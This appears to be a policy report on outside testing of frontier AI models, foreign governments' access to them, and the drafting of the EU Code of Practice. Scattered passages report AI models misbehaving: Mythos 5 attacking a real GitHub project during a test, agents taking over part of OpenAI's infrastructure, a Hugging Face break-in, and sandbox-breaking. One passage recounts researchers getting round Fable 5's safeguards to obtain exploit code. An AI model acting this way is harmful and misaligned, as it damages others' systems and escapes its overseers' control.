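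The most direct evidence from frontier AI concerns the choice of research questions. OpenAI decided what METR could investigate, though no one suppressed a finding. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI and had asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example. For the first phase, OpenAI agreed to an assessment of a single training run and acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. A broader look at OpenAI's monitoring may follow if the two sides agree on its scope.

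METR's record also counts against the stronger claim that evaluators go easy on their hosts. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund the group and that it accepts no payment for its evaluations. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Anthropic gave METR more access after the group's critical review in May. But METR still needs the companies' permission to see anything internal, and it uses the free tokens they provide for its own research as well as for evaluations. Anthropic was also promoting outside evaluation at the time, so its tolerance of criticism is weak evidence of how other companies would react.

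Defenders of these arrangements reply that no outsider can study the models without a company's help, which is true of unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models' scores made that explanation much harder to defend.

The reply is weaker for models that are already public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that were done without help from either company. Rodriguez also describes an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, who used public data to test METR's result about Anthropic. He expected to cast doubt on the result, but his test convinced him of it.

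Even when researchers need access, someone other than the company could set the terms. Bank regulators station their own inspectors permanently in the largest banks, and a bank cannot choose them or make them leave. Anthropic has compared its new arrangement with METR to these inspectors, but METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

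## Dealing with foreign governments and international bodies

A government outside the United States that wants to examine an unreleased American model needs an invitation from the developer, much as METR does. Events in 2026 showed that it may also need the US government's permission. Britain's testers had better access than any other foreign country's, but they missed one important model that year and had to lobby for the next ones. The European Union waited months for a model that American companies were already using.

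### What developers have promised abroad

Most of these relationships are based on memoranda that neither side can enforce. In July 2025, OpenAI signed one with the British government that covered data centres, AI in public services and the exchange of technical information with UK AISI. A year later, OpenAI was still giving the institute early access to its models. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a Cabinet Office statement that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September 2026.

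Outsiders usually can't tell which companies let governments test their models early. In January 2026 a parliamentarian pointed out that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access to test Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

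Agreements elsewhere have brought less. In October 2025, Anthropic signed a memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute on evaluation methods, and OpenAI signed one with South Korea's science ministry that dealt mainly with data centres. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, developers promised anonymised data on how people use AI, and better tests in more languages. Even so, none of the three countries' institutes took part in testing Mythos Preview that April. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The most likely reason is capacity. UK AISI had £360 million in public funding and published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and few other institutes could have offered the company anything similar.

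The best-known promises to foreign governments are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish, before the next summit in February 2025, a framework setting out the level at which it would consider severe risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

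METR's December 2025 review of such frameworks covers 12 companies, all of them signatories. They include the large American developers, although xAI had only a draft ready by the deadline. The review does not cover the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Publishing a framework costs a company little compared with holding back a model. Because each company sets its own thresholds, outsiders can seldom tell whether one has broken its promise to hold a model back. They have had more success in checking transparency. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring them.

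Under the Seoul text, companies also promise foreign governments less than its setting suggests. It names companies' home governments as an example of who should receive details too sensitive to publish, so an American developer could fully keep that promise without telling the British or South Korean government anything.

Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of testing institutes in November 2024. Its first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1, and the institutes didn't need Meta's permission because the company had already put the model's weights online. Closed models are harder to share. In April 2024, the American and British institutes agreed to share access to models as well as research. UK AISI's summary of its May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute mentions only best practices and research findings.

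Developers have mostly taken part in United Nations discussions as speakers. Jack Clark of Anthropic briefed the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023 and argued that governments should not leave the technology to companies. He signed nothing, and the Council adopted no resolution. The General Assembly later created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Shortly before that meeting, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that even minimal global rules, such as shared monitoring or emergency contacts between governments, had no chance without the United States and its AI companies. In September, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a single set of global principles during a trip to the General Assembly. President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme",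 Business Standard reported.

### The June order

In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos. The EU lost that access days later, when the Commerce Department's order of June 12 cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and gave no details of the security concern. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Four days later, a peer complained in the House of Lords that Trump had allowed less than 90 minutes for the cut-off, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

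The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but several of the models were on public sale, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat much of the test. If Anthropic was right, foreign hospitals, banks and government testers lost access to the models covered by the order because of a weakness that gave attackers no new abilities.

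Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then announced that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The word "approve" was striking because an executive order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing of new models.

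The settlement gave Washington a say in later releases. Anthropic agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to Lutnick's letter, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, from a small news site, adds that the department reserved the right to bring the controls back. In its own account, Anthropic promised American agencies:

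- earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- staff and computing power for government testing and research
- quick notice of serious ways round its safeguards
- its reports on malicious users before publication

Foreign governments got no such list. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners, including some international ones.

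Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to parts of this. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman accepted the case for extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

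Allied governments had little opportunity to object. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France that month, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that they did not discuss the order. Chatham House reported attempts at the summit to negotiate a scheme giving "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. At a meeting in Seoul, delegates from national AI safety institutes asked only that the US government give them relevant information before it next took such a step. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's institute, said the restrictions had unsettled his counterparts (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

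Britain fared better than most in June. A minister told the Lords that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release. Anthropic, defending itself, listed the institute among the testers who had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. UK AISI was also using Mythos 5 in July, when Anthropic could otherwise offer it only to selected American organisations.

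### Britain misses a model

On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting UK AISI test it first. The Financial Times, as relayed by Kelly, reported that comparable American organisations had received access and that British officials feared American developers were turning protectionist. Anthropic gave no reason. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to add others.

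UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He stressed that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before release and that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it examine models with big jumps in capability. This was a fair point about OpenAI, but the gap mattered because the Mythos series had caused most of the alarm about hacking.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Two days before the Politico report, Trump had met Burnham in New York, and the companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It is unclear whether UK AISI saw any of those three in advance. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold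 new AI models*, Kelly (2026) wrote that UK AISI would not get to test them, which goes further than the reported request for American agencies to test first.

A senior American official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is believable if the policy concerned only the order of testing. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and Astra before their release, but American agencies may have seen both first, and OpenAI had put Astra through the voluntary framework. The British can still miss out by going second, because they would have only a weekend to test a model if American agencies finished on a Friday and the company launched it on Monday.

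The official's reason does not fully explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release. Ticong pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also had to limit Mythos 5 to American organisations, yet UK AISI could test it. Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a UK AISI test in July, which might have made an American official hesitate to give the same testers its successor. This is a guess, and the official quoted by Politico did not mention the attack.

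Commentators drew very different lessons, and The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collected several of them. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Washington would keep treating its lead in AI as a security asset, and that any British strategy relying on UK AISI for more than two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent", partly because UK AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wanted governments to make testing mandatory, because an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth".

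The British government avoided a public quarrel. It said it was working closely with the US government and the companies, and that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". In private, Narayan lobbied for a change, and on October 12 he announced that UK AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He named only one of the models UK AISI was then testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

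Most of what is known about the reversal comes from British ministers and newspapers, who did not say whether American agencies still go first or what Britain offered in return. But UK AISI's early access to the next Mythos model supports Narayan's account. UK AISI tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its November release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

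When asked how long the arrangement would continue, Narayan said that a country dependent on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about whether any agreement would last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### What Brussels could demand

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a much longer wait than UK AISI:

| Model (2026) | UK AISI | ENISA |
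|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Tested it within a week of the announcement | No access that spring |
| Mythos 5, June | Before release | September, three months after release |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Not before release | No access by mid-September |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Before release | About a week after release |

The dates for ENISA come from Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA* and Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. TecnoAndroid puts the wait for Mythos at five months because it counts from the April announcement of Mythos Preview.

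European complaints began in the spring. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview mainly to American technology companies, and TNO, a Dutch research institute, noted that outsiders could not verify the model's claimed capabilities. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked for ENISA to be given the ability to test such systems. They worried that European hospitals and power companies would face the same attacks as American ones but get the warnings later.

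Unlike Britain, the EU has a law it can rely on. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2, 2026. RUSI contrasts them with the American arrangement, in which officials apply a classified threshold.

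ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about five weeks after the powers took effect. TecnoAndroid describes this as one of the first uses of those powers, but the evidence for that is thin. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that Brussels had been negotiating for the model and that Anthropic granted access. The prospect of a formal demand may have helped the negotiators. But Anthropic had been waiting for American permission to add international partners, and that permission would explain the timing equally well.

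The regulator is the Commission's AI Office, not ENISA. The AI Office has the power to evaluate models, and RUSI writes that developers are reluctant to give it access because it can act against them on what it finds. Government bodies that want access therefore have an incentive not to hold power over developers. UK AISI holds none, which may be part of the reason Britain got access first.

OpenAI was quicker to offer Europeans help with cyber defence. In July it gave the EU access to its models through Daybreak, a programme for selected cybersecurity partners. ENISA used one of the models to check open-source vulnerability-tracking software and found four flaws. The worst, which scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, could have let an attacker take over a user's account. France and Germany have similar arrangements. This work is useful, but it does not test whether a model is dangerous, and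 it makes Europeans more dependent on a supplier they cannot control. Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, told Clubic in June that French rules could guard against some risks of foreign technology, but could not guarantee access if another government blocked its export.

In October, the AI Office took a firmer tone and demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins during testing, after concluding that the companies had not volunteered enough, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. It is not publicly known whether its letters were formal decisions or simple requests. A Commission official rejected the objection that the AI Act does not cover tests before release, arguing that it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. If a court agreed, the Commission would have a claim to information about models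 that are not on sale in Europe.

In early December, EU digital ministers called for an international agreement on controlling AI, partly in response to an essay by Amodei, who had again urged developers to slow down. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said that when the head of even one leading lab publishes such an essay, governments must act, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Hungary had proposed compulsory independent evaluators inside the labs before the essay appeared, though the essay probably helped get the subject discussed.

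### Relying on goodwill and on Washington

In 2026 a foreign government could rely on a developer's help as long as the developer wanted to give it and the White House did not object. Both conditions held for Britain for most of the year. When one of them stopped holding in September, the memoranda gave Britain no remedy, and ministers needed about six weeks to restore the previous arrangement.

Being good at testing gives a government some leverage. UK AISI finds weaknesses that developers want to know about, and a clean result from a respected foreign tester can help a company answer accusations of recklessness. Anthropic used UK AISI's work this way in June but did not persuade the Commerce Department. Being useful to a company also gives a government little leverage when the company is not the one refusing.

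A legal right to test would protect a government against a reluctant company. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out in the House of Commons in May that UK AISI's early testing had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and that even Steve Bannon wanted compulsory vetting. But British and European laws set conditions on what companies sell in Britain or Europe. They have much less power over a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. If the US government forbade an American company to share a model that the EU had demanded to see, the company would readily keep the model out of Europe rather than break either side's law.

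Countries can also try to build their own models. The British government told the Lords that it was investing £1.6 billion, with £1.1 billion for AI hardware and £500 million for British AI companies. That is a large sum for a government, but Amazon expects to spend far more in an average week of 2026. Britain's investment might buy it some influence over parts of the supply chain, which is closer to what Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, asked for in an April speech arguing for more "control and leverage" over AI (*Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, Caithness Business, 2026).

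Even a government with good access may not pass on what it learns. In September, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained that his committee had asked in July to meet UK AISI, waited almost two months for an answer, and was then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. He wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026) that this was not how public institutions should work with Parliament. UK AISI does publish some of its findings. In October, it released a detailed review of the incident involving Mythos 5 on the same day that Anthropic released its own analysis, so the two were still working together on a difficult subject less than two weeks after Narayan's announcement. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the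 transcript, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

### Chinese developers and informal talks

Governments shut out of American models can download Chinese ones, because Chinese developers release many of their best models with open weights. Anyone can run, test or modify these models without permission. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. UK AISI and CAISI could assess Kimi K3 without relying on its developer's cooperation.

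The drawback of open weights is that testers who download a model get it on the same day as attackers, and the developer cannot recall it if the testers find something alarming. Open weights solve the problem of access, but they prevent the private warning before release that makes UK AISI's work with American companies valuable.

At home, Chinese developers have less choice about talking to officials. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register their models with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The assessment focuses on political and other prohibited content, so it does little to test whether a model can hack. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to test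 their models for weaknesses and to be more open about safety. American companies had made similar promises to the White House the year before.

Chinese developers have communicated with foreign governments mostly through summits. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments on the first day, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, but METR found no published framework from any of them in its review. They may have unreleased internal rules, but a foreign official would have no way to check them.

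American and Chinese specialists have talked more freely in informal, or track II, dialogues, where nobody officially represents a government. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. The Chinese side included people from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions. Officials in Washington, London and Beijing knew about the meetings. The participants discussed the risks of AI, encouraged investment in safety research and planned to meet again.

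Nobody in Geneva could commit a company or a government to anything, which is probably why both sides came. It also makes the results hard to trace. Participants may have passed ideas on to officials, but they published no joint text to compare with later policy. Scientists in a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, did publish one after meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or help anyone build weapons of mass destruction. No government has to follow these proposals, and the commitments developers made in Seoul two months later let each company set its own limits.

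Informal contacts of this kind may matter more if the United States and China both tighten controls, a prospect that worries Kim, the head of South Korea's institute. If the Chinese government told its developers to stop publishing their model weights, countries outside the leading group would lose the only advanced models they can now examine without permission.

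## Drafting the European code of practice with developers

The AI Act lets the European Commission demand models and documents from developers, but it contains little detail on how a developer should assess a dangerous model. Most of that detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in 2024 and 2025 with regular input from the companies it covers. The Commission released three drafts before the final text, so the changes in wording are public, but it is harder to find out who asked for them.

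### Why the EU used a code

The AI Act works like a product safety law. As CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains, the Act relies heavily on harmonised standards, the detailed rules that European standards bodies write to help companies comply. Article 56 provided for a code to help developers of general-purpose models comply, and the drafters said it could be used until the EU adopts standards.

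Campaigners give a more political explanation. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, based on a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, traces the Code to a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023. According to the report, the EU institutions severely weakened most of the binding duties for general-purpose models during those talks and left important protections to a voluntary code. The two explanations are compatible, since a code is easier to update than a law but also moves difficult decisions out of the legislature.

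Developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. A company that signs can show that it complies by following the Code, while one that refuses has to show it some other way. The chapter on safety and security, which is the strictest, applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

### How the drafting worked

The Commission's AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups, looking for expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards and Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright, so the small circle of experts behind the international and Californian reports also helped write the Code.

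Drafting began on September 30, 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. Model providers had a separate workshop on October 23, three weeks before the first draft came out, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs reported 427 written submissions to an opening consultation and 354 to a survey on the first draft. They said the feedback had led to substantial changes, but did not attribute any change to a particular group.

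Participants had 27 days, over Christmas, to comment on the second draft and 19 to comment on the third, which appeared in March 2025. The final text came out on July 10, more than two months after the deadline in the Act.

### What changed between the drafts

The European Commission published the first draft of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on November 14, 2024, with boxes of open questions for readers, such as what should count as a serious incident. Most of those questions had answers by July 2025, when Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) completed the code's safety chapter.

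| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | "Sufficient" expert testing before release, for example by the AI Office | Testing by qualified independent evaluators, with two exemptions | Unnamed companies resisted outside evaluation, according to one nonprofit source |
| Named risks | Six, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research | Four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; manipulation | Google and Microsoft, on discrimination; unclear on AI research |
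| Incident reports | Serious incidents and near misses, with no fixed deadlines | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days; near misses reported only as background data | Unclear |
| Risk report on a new model | Before the decision to release | By release day, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Unclear |

The final text is mostly firmer on outside evaluation. Evaluators must not depend on the company financially. The company must give them adequate access and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The company may not store or analyse what evaluators type into the model without their permission.

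Two exemptions weaken the requirement for outside testing. A company can skip it if a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. A model that is clearly more capable than its predecessor would not qualify for the first exemption, but a company that makes little effort to find evaluators might well qualify for the second. The chairs had raised both ideas themselves in the first draft, where they asked when outside assessment would be "counterproductive or unnecessary" and how to allow for the immaturity of the evaluation industry. Industry pressure could still explain the exemptions, but without a document showing what any company requested, there is no good case that companies influenced them.

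Incident reporting became stricter on timing and narrower in scope. Under the first draft, companies were to set up processes for reporting near misses to the AI Office. A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Under the final text, companies are still expected to consider near misses when they identify risks, but the incident-reporting rules mention them only as supporting data in a report on an actual incident. OpenAI's discovery in July 2026 that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure, days before the Hugging Face break-in, looks a lot like a near miss.

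The final text also gives the AI Office less warning. Under the first draft, the office would have received a company's risk report before the company decided to release the model. The final text lets the company submit the report on the day of release, when officials can do much less with it.

### The discrimination clause

The best-documented request concerns large-scale discrimination. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI code* lists it as one of the six systemic risks in the first draft. The second draft separated systemic risks, which companies had to assess, from optional "additional risks for consideration", and kept discrimination among the systemic risks. Google and Microsoft then argued, in confidential papers for EU member states, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged on the optional list. The third draft moved it there.

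This comes close to passing the test of influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl saw the company papers that record the request. The companies must have written them after December 19, 2024, when the second draft introduced the two-level list, and by the investigators' account they did so before the third draft. The policy then changed to fully match what the companies wanted.

Another explanation is harder to dismiss: the chairs may have concluded that the clause did not fit the law. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can also discriminate on a large scale. That definition had not changed since December, so something else may have prompted the move, although the chairs had warned in the second draft that they might not have revised unchanged passages yet. The definition also mentions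 harm to fundamental rights, so a lawyer could have defended keeping discrimination on the list.

Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their papers, which the investigators treat as a sign of coordination. They are probably right, but coordination between the companies does not show that they influenced the chairs. The evidence of influence would be much stronger if a distinctive phrase from the papers appeared in the third draft. The companies' lobbying plausibly contributed to the change, but the evidence does not show that the chairs would have kept discrimination on the list without it.

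In March 2025, members of the European Parliament complained in a letter that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law, as ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported. In the final text, non-discrimination is among the examples that companies "will draw upon" when they list possible risks. This is firmer than the earlier "potential consideration", but companies still decide whether the risk from their own model is systemic. The letter came before the change, which partly met the members' complaint, so they have about as good a claim to influence as Google and Microsoft do.

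Automated AI research is also no longer a separate item on the list. The final text treats it as a possible source of risk and mentions models that create or improve other models under "loss of control". Nobody has shown that a company asked for this change. The change matters more now that METR has found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

### The campaigners' investigation

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published their investigation on April 30, 2025, after interviewing insiders and analysing lobbying papers. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and used them to get a weaker Code.

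The investigators' evidence on access is strong. Model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, and American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations had to rely mainly on working groups and crowded plenary meetings, where they could submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they liked, but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Sources told the investigators that the AI Office never circulated minutes of the provider workshops, although it had promised to. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and heard there that only minor changes were still possible.

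The investigators also looked at the three consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. According to insiders, the consultants reviewed or summarised written feedback for the drafters, which could in principle lead to information capture. The investigators found no slanted summaries, and an academic they consulted said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

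Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the "same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels", according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). The second claim is hard to accept, because the chairs listed provider workshops among the main features of the process. He could have argued more convincingly that companies won't discuss some of what they know about their models in front of competitors and campaigners. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, quoted by the investigators, saw the arrangement as a compromise in which civil society got a role that the Act did not require and providers got direct access.

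When the Code came out, the chairs wrote in a statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had used feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. They called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. Google had complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true of the number of organisations involved, but not of time with the chairs. Meta dismissed the second draft as "regulatory overreach". Wavestone would not describe its work for the AI Office, and the other two consultancies did not reply.

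Both groups campaign against corporate influence, and their report has predictable weaknesses. It concentrates on changes that companies wanted and got, so readers cannot tell how often companies asked for changes and did not get them. The investigators say they asked the Commission and the consultants for comment, but do not mention asking Google or Microsoft. Many of the sources are anonymous. The report also came out ten weeks before the final text, too early to take account of its partly restored coverage of discrimination or its firmer rules on evaluators.

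Companies may have gained more influence after that. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025) that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and shown the latest version only to them. Paul Nemitz was a director at the Commission until that year, so he may well have known, but the article is an opinion piece and cites no documents for this claim. If the claim is right, the final round was the least open part of the process. The public drafts don't show which changes were made in that round and which were made earlier.

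### Who signed

By the summer of 2025, officials badly wanted companies to sign the Code. One civil society representative told the investigators that it would be "a joke" without signatures, so the drafters would offer companies "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, since it could make the Code the official test of compliance whether or not anyone signed.

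The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows what each company decided:

| Decision | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta, among others |

Meta had said in February 2025, months before the final text existed, that it would not sign. Its refusal is therefore poor evidence about the Code's quality, though it shows that the later concessions did not persuade the company. No Chinese frontier developer is on the list either.

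xAI's choice suggests that the safety rules were not the main obstacle. A nonprofit source had told the investigators much the same, saying that industry resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. The third draft had already softened the copyright rules considerably. Where companies would have had to carry out "copyright due diligence" on other people's datasets, for example, they now had only to make reasonable efforts to obtain information.

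### Enforcement since August 2026

Signatories have promised to give the AI Office their safety frameworks without redactions, and to redact their reports on individual models only where national security law requires it. That exception could matter for American developers, whose government has already restricted what they share abroad.

The AI Office could only engage with companies informally during the Code's first year, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents and models from companies, order them to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

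So far the AI Office has mostly kept talking to providers. The European Commission described "technical compliance dialogues" with them as the office's first tool of choice, and wrote that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the Code. These conversations can solve practical problems quickly, but they give companies another chance to influence what the rules mean, and outsiders have even less to compare than they did during the drafting.

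The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology firms, complained in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Europe had responded to the first recorded autonomous break-in with "silence". The AI Office's demand in October for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, its firmest publicly known step, partly answers that complaint. Staffing may limit how much more the office can do. In July 2025, the chairs wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody at the office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

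### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of a wider package called the Digital Omnibus. The main change would postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education, policing and critical infrastructure. The proposal did not delay enforcement against frontier developers.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the package with the lobbying positions of technology companies and their associations. In extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026), they argue that the Commission adopted "key lobbying messages" from an industry that, by their count, spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU. This is a weaker claim than saying it copied the industry's wording. Overlap in general messages cannot show who persuaded the Commission, because a message such as "rules should not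 hold back innovation" could come from a company, but also from Mario Draghi's September 2024 report on European competitiveness or from that November's Budapest Declaration, which called for a "simplification revolution".

The later texts are more informative. Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) compares the Commission's proposal with the positions that the Council, which represents national governments, and the Parliament adopted in March 2026:

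| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council and Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | Delay of up to 16 months, depending on when standards and guidance were ready | Fixed dates: December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI covered by product-safety laws |
| Sensitive personal data used to detect bias | Looser conditions | Only when strictly necessary |
| Systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules | No registration | The Council restored registration |
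| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No new ban | A ban |

Industry did best on the delay. Legislators moved the start date for most high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to a fixed date 16 months later, December 2, 2027. This was the longest delay the Commission had offered, and it removed the chance of an earlier start. Industry representatives had also held a large majority at five "reality check" meetings that the Commission ran on the package. But the standards and guidance were late, which was a good reason for delay regardless of what companies wanted. Lobbying may have affected the length of the delay more than the decision to delay, though the texts aren't enough to establish that.

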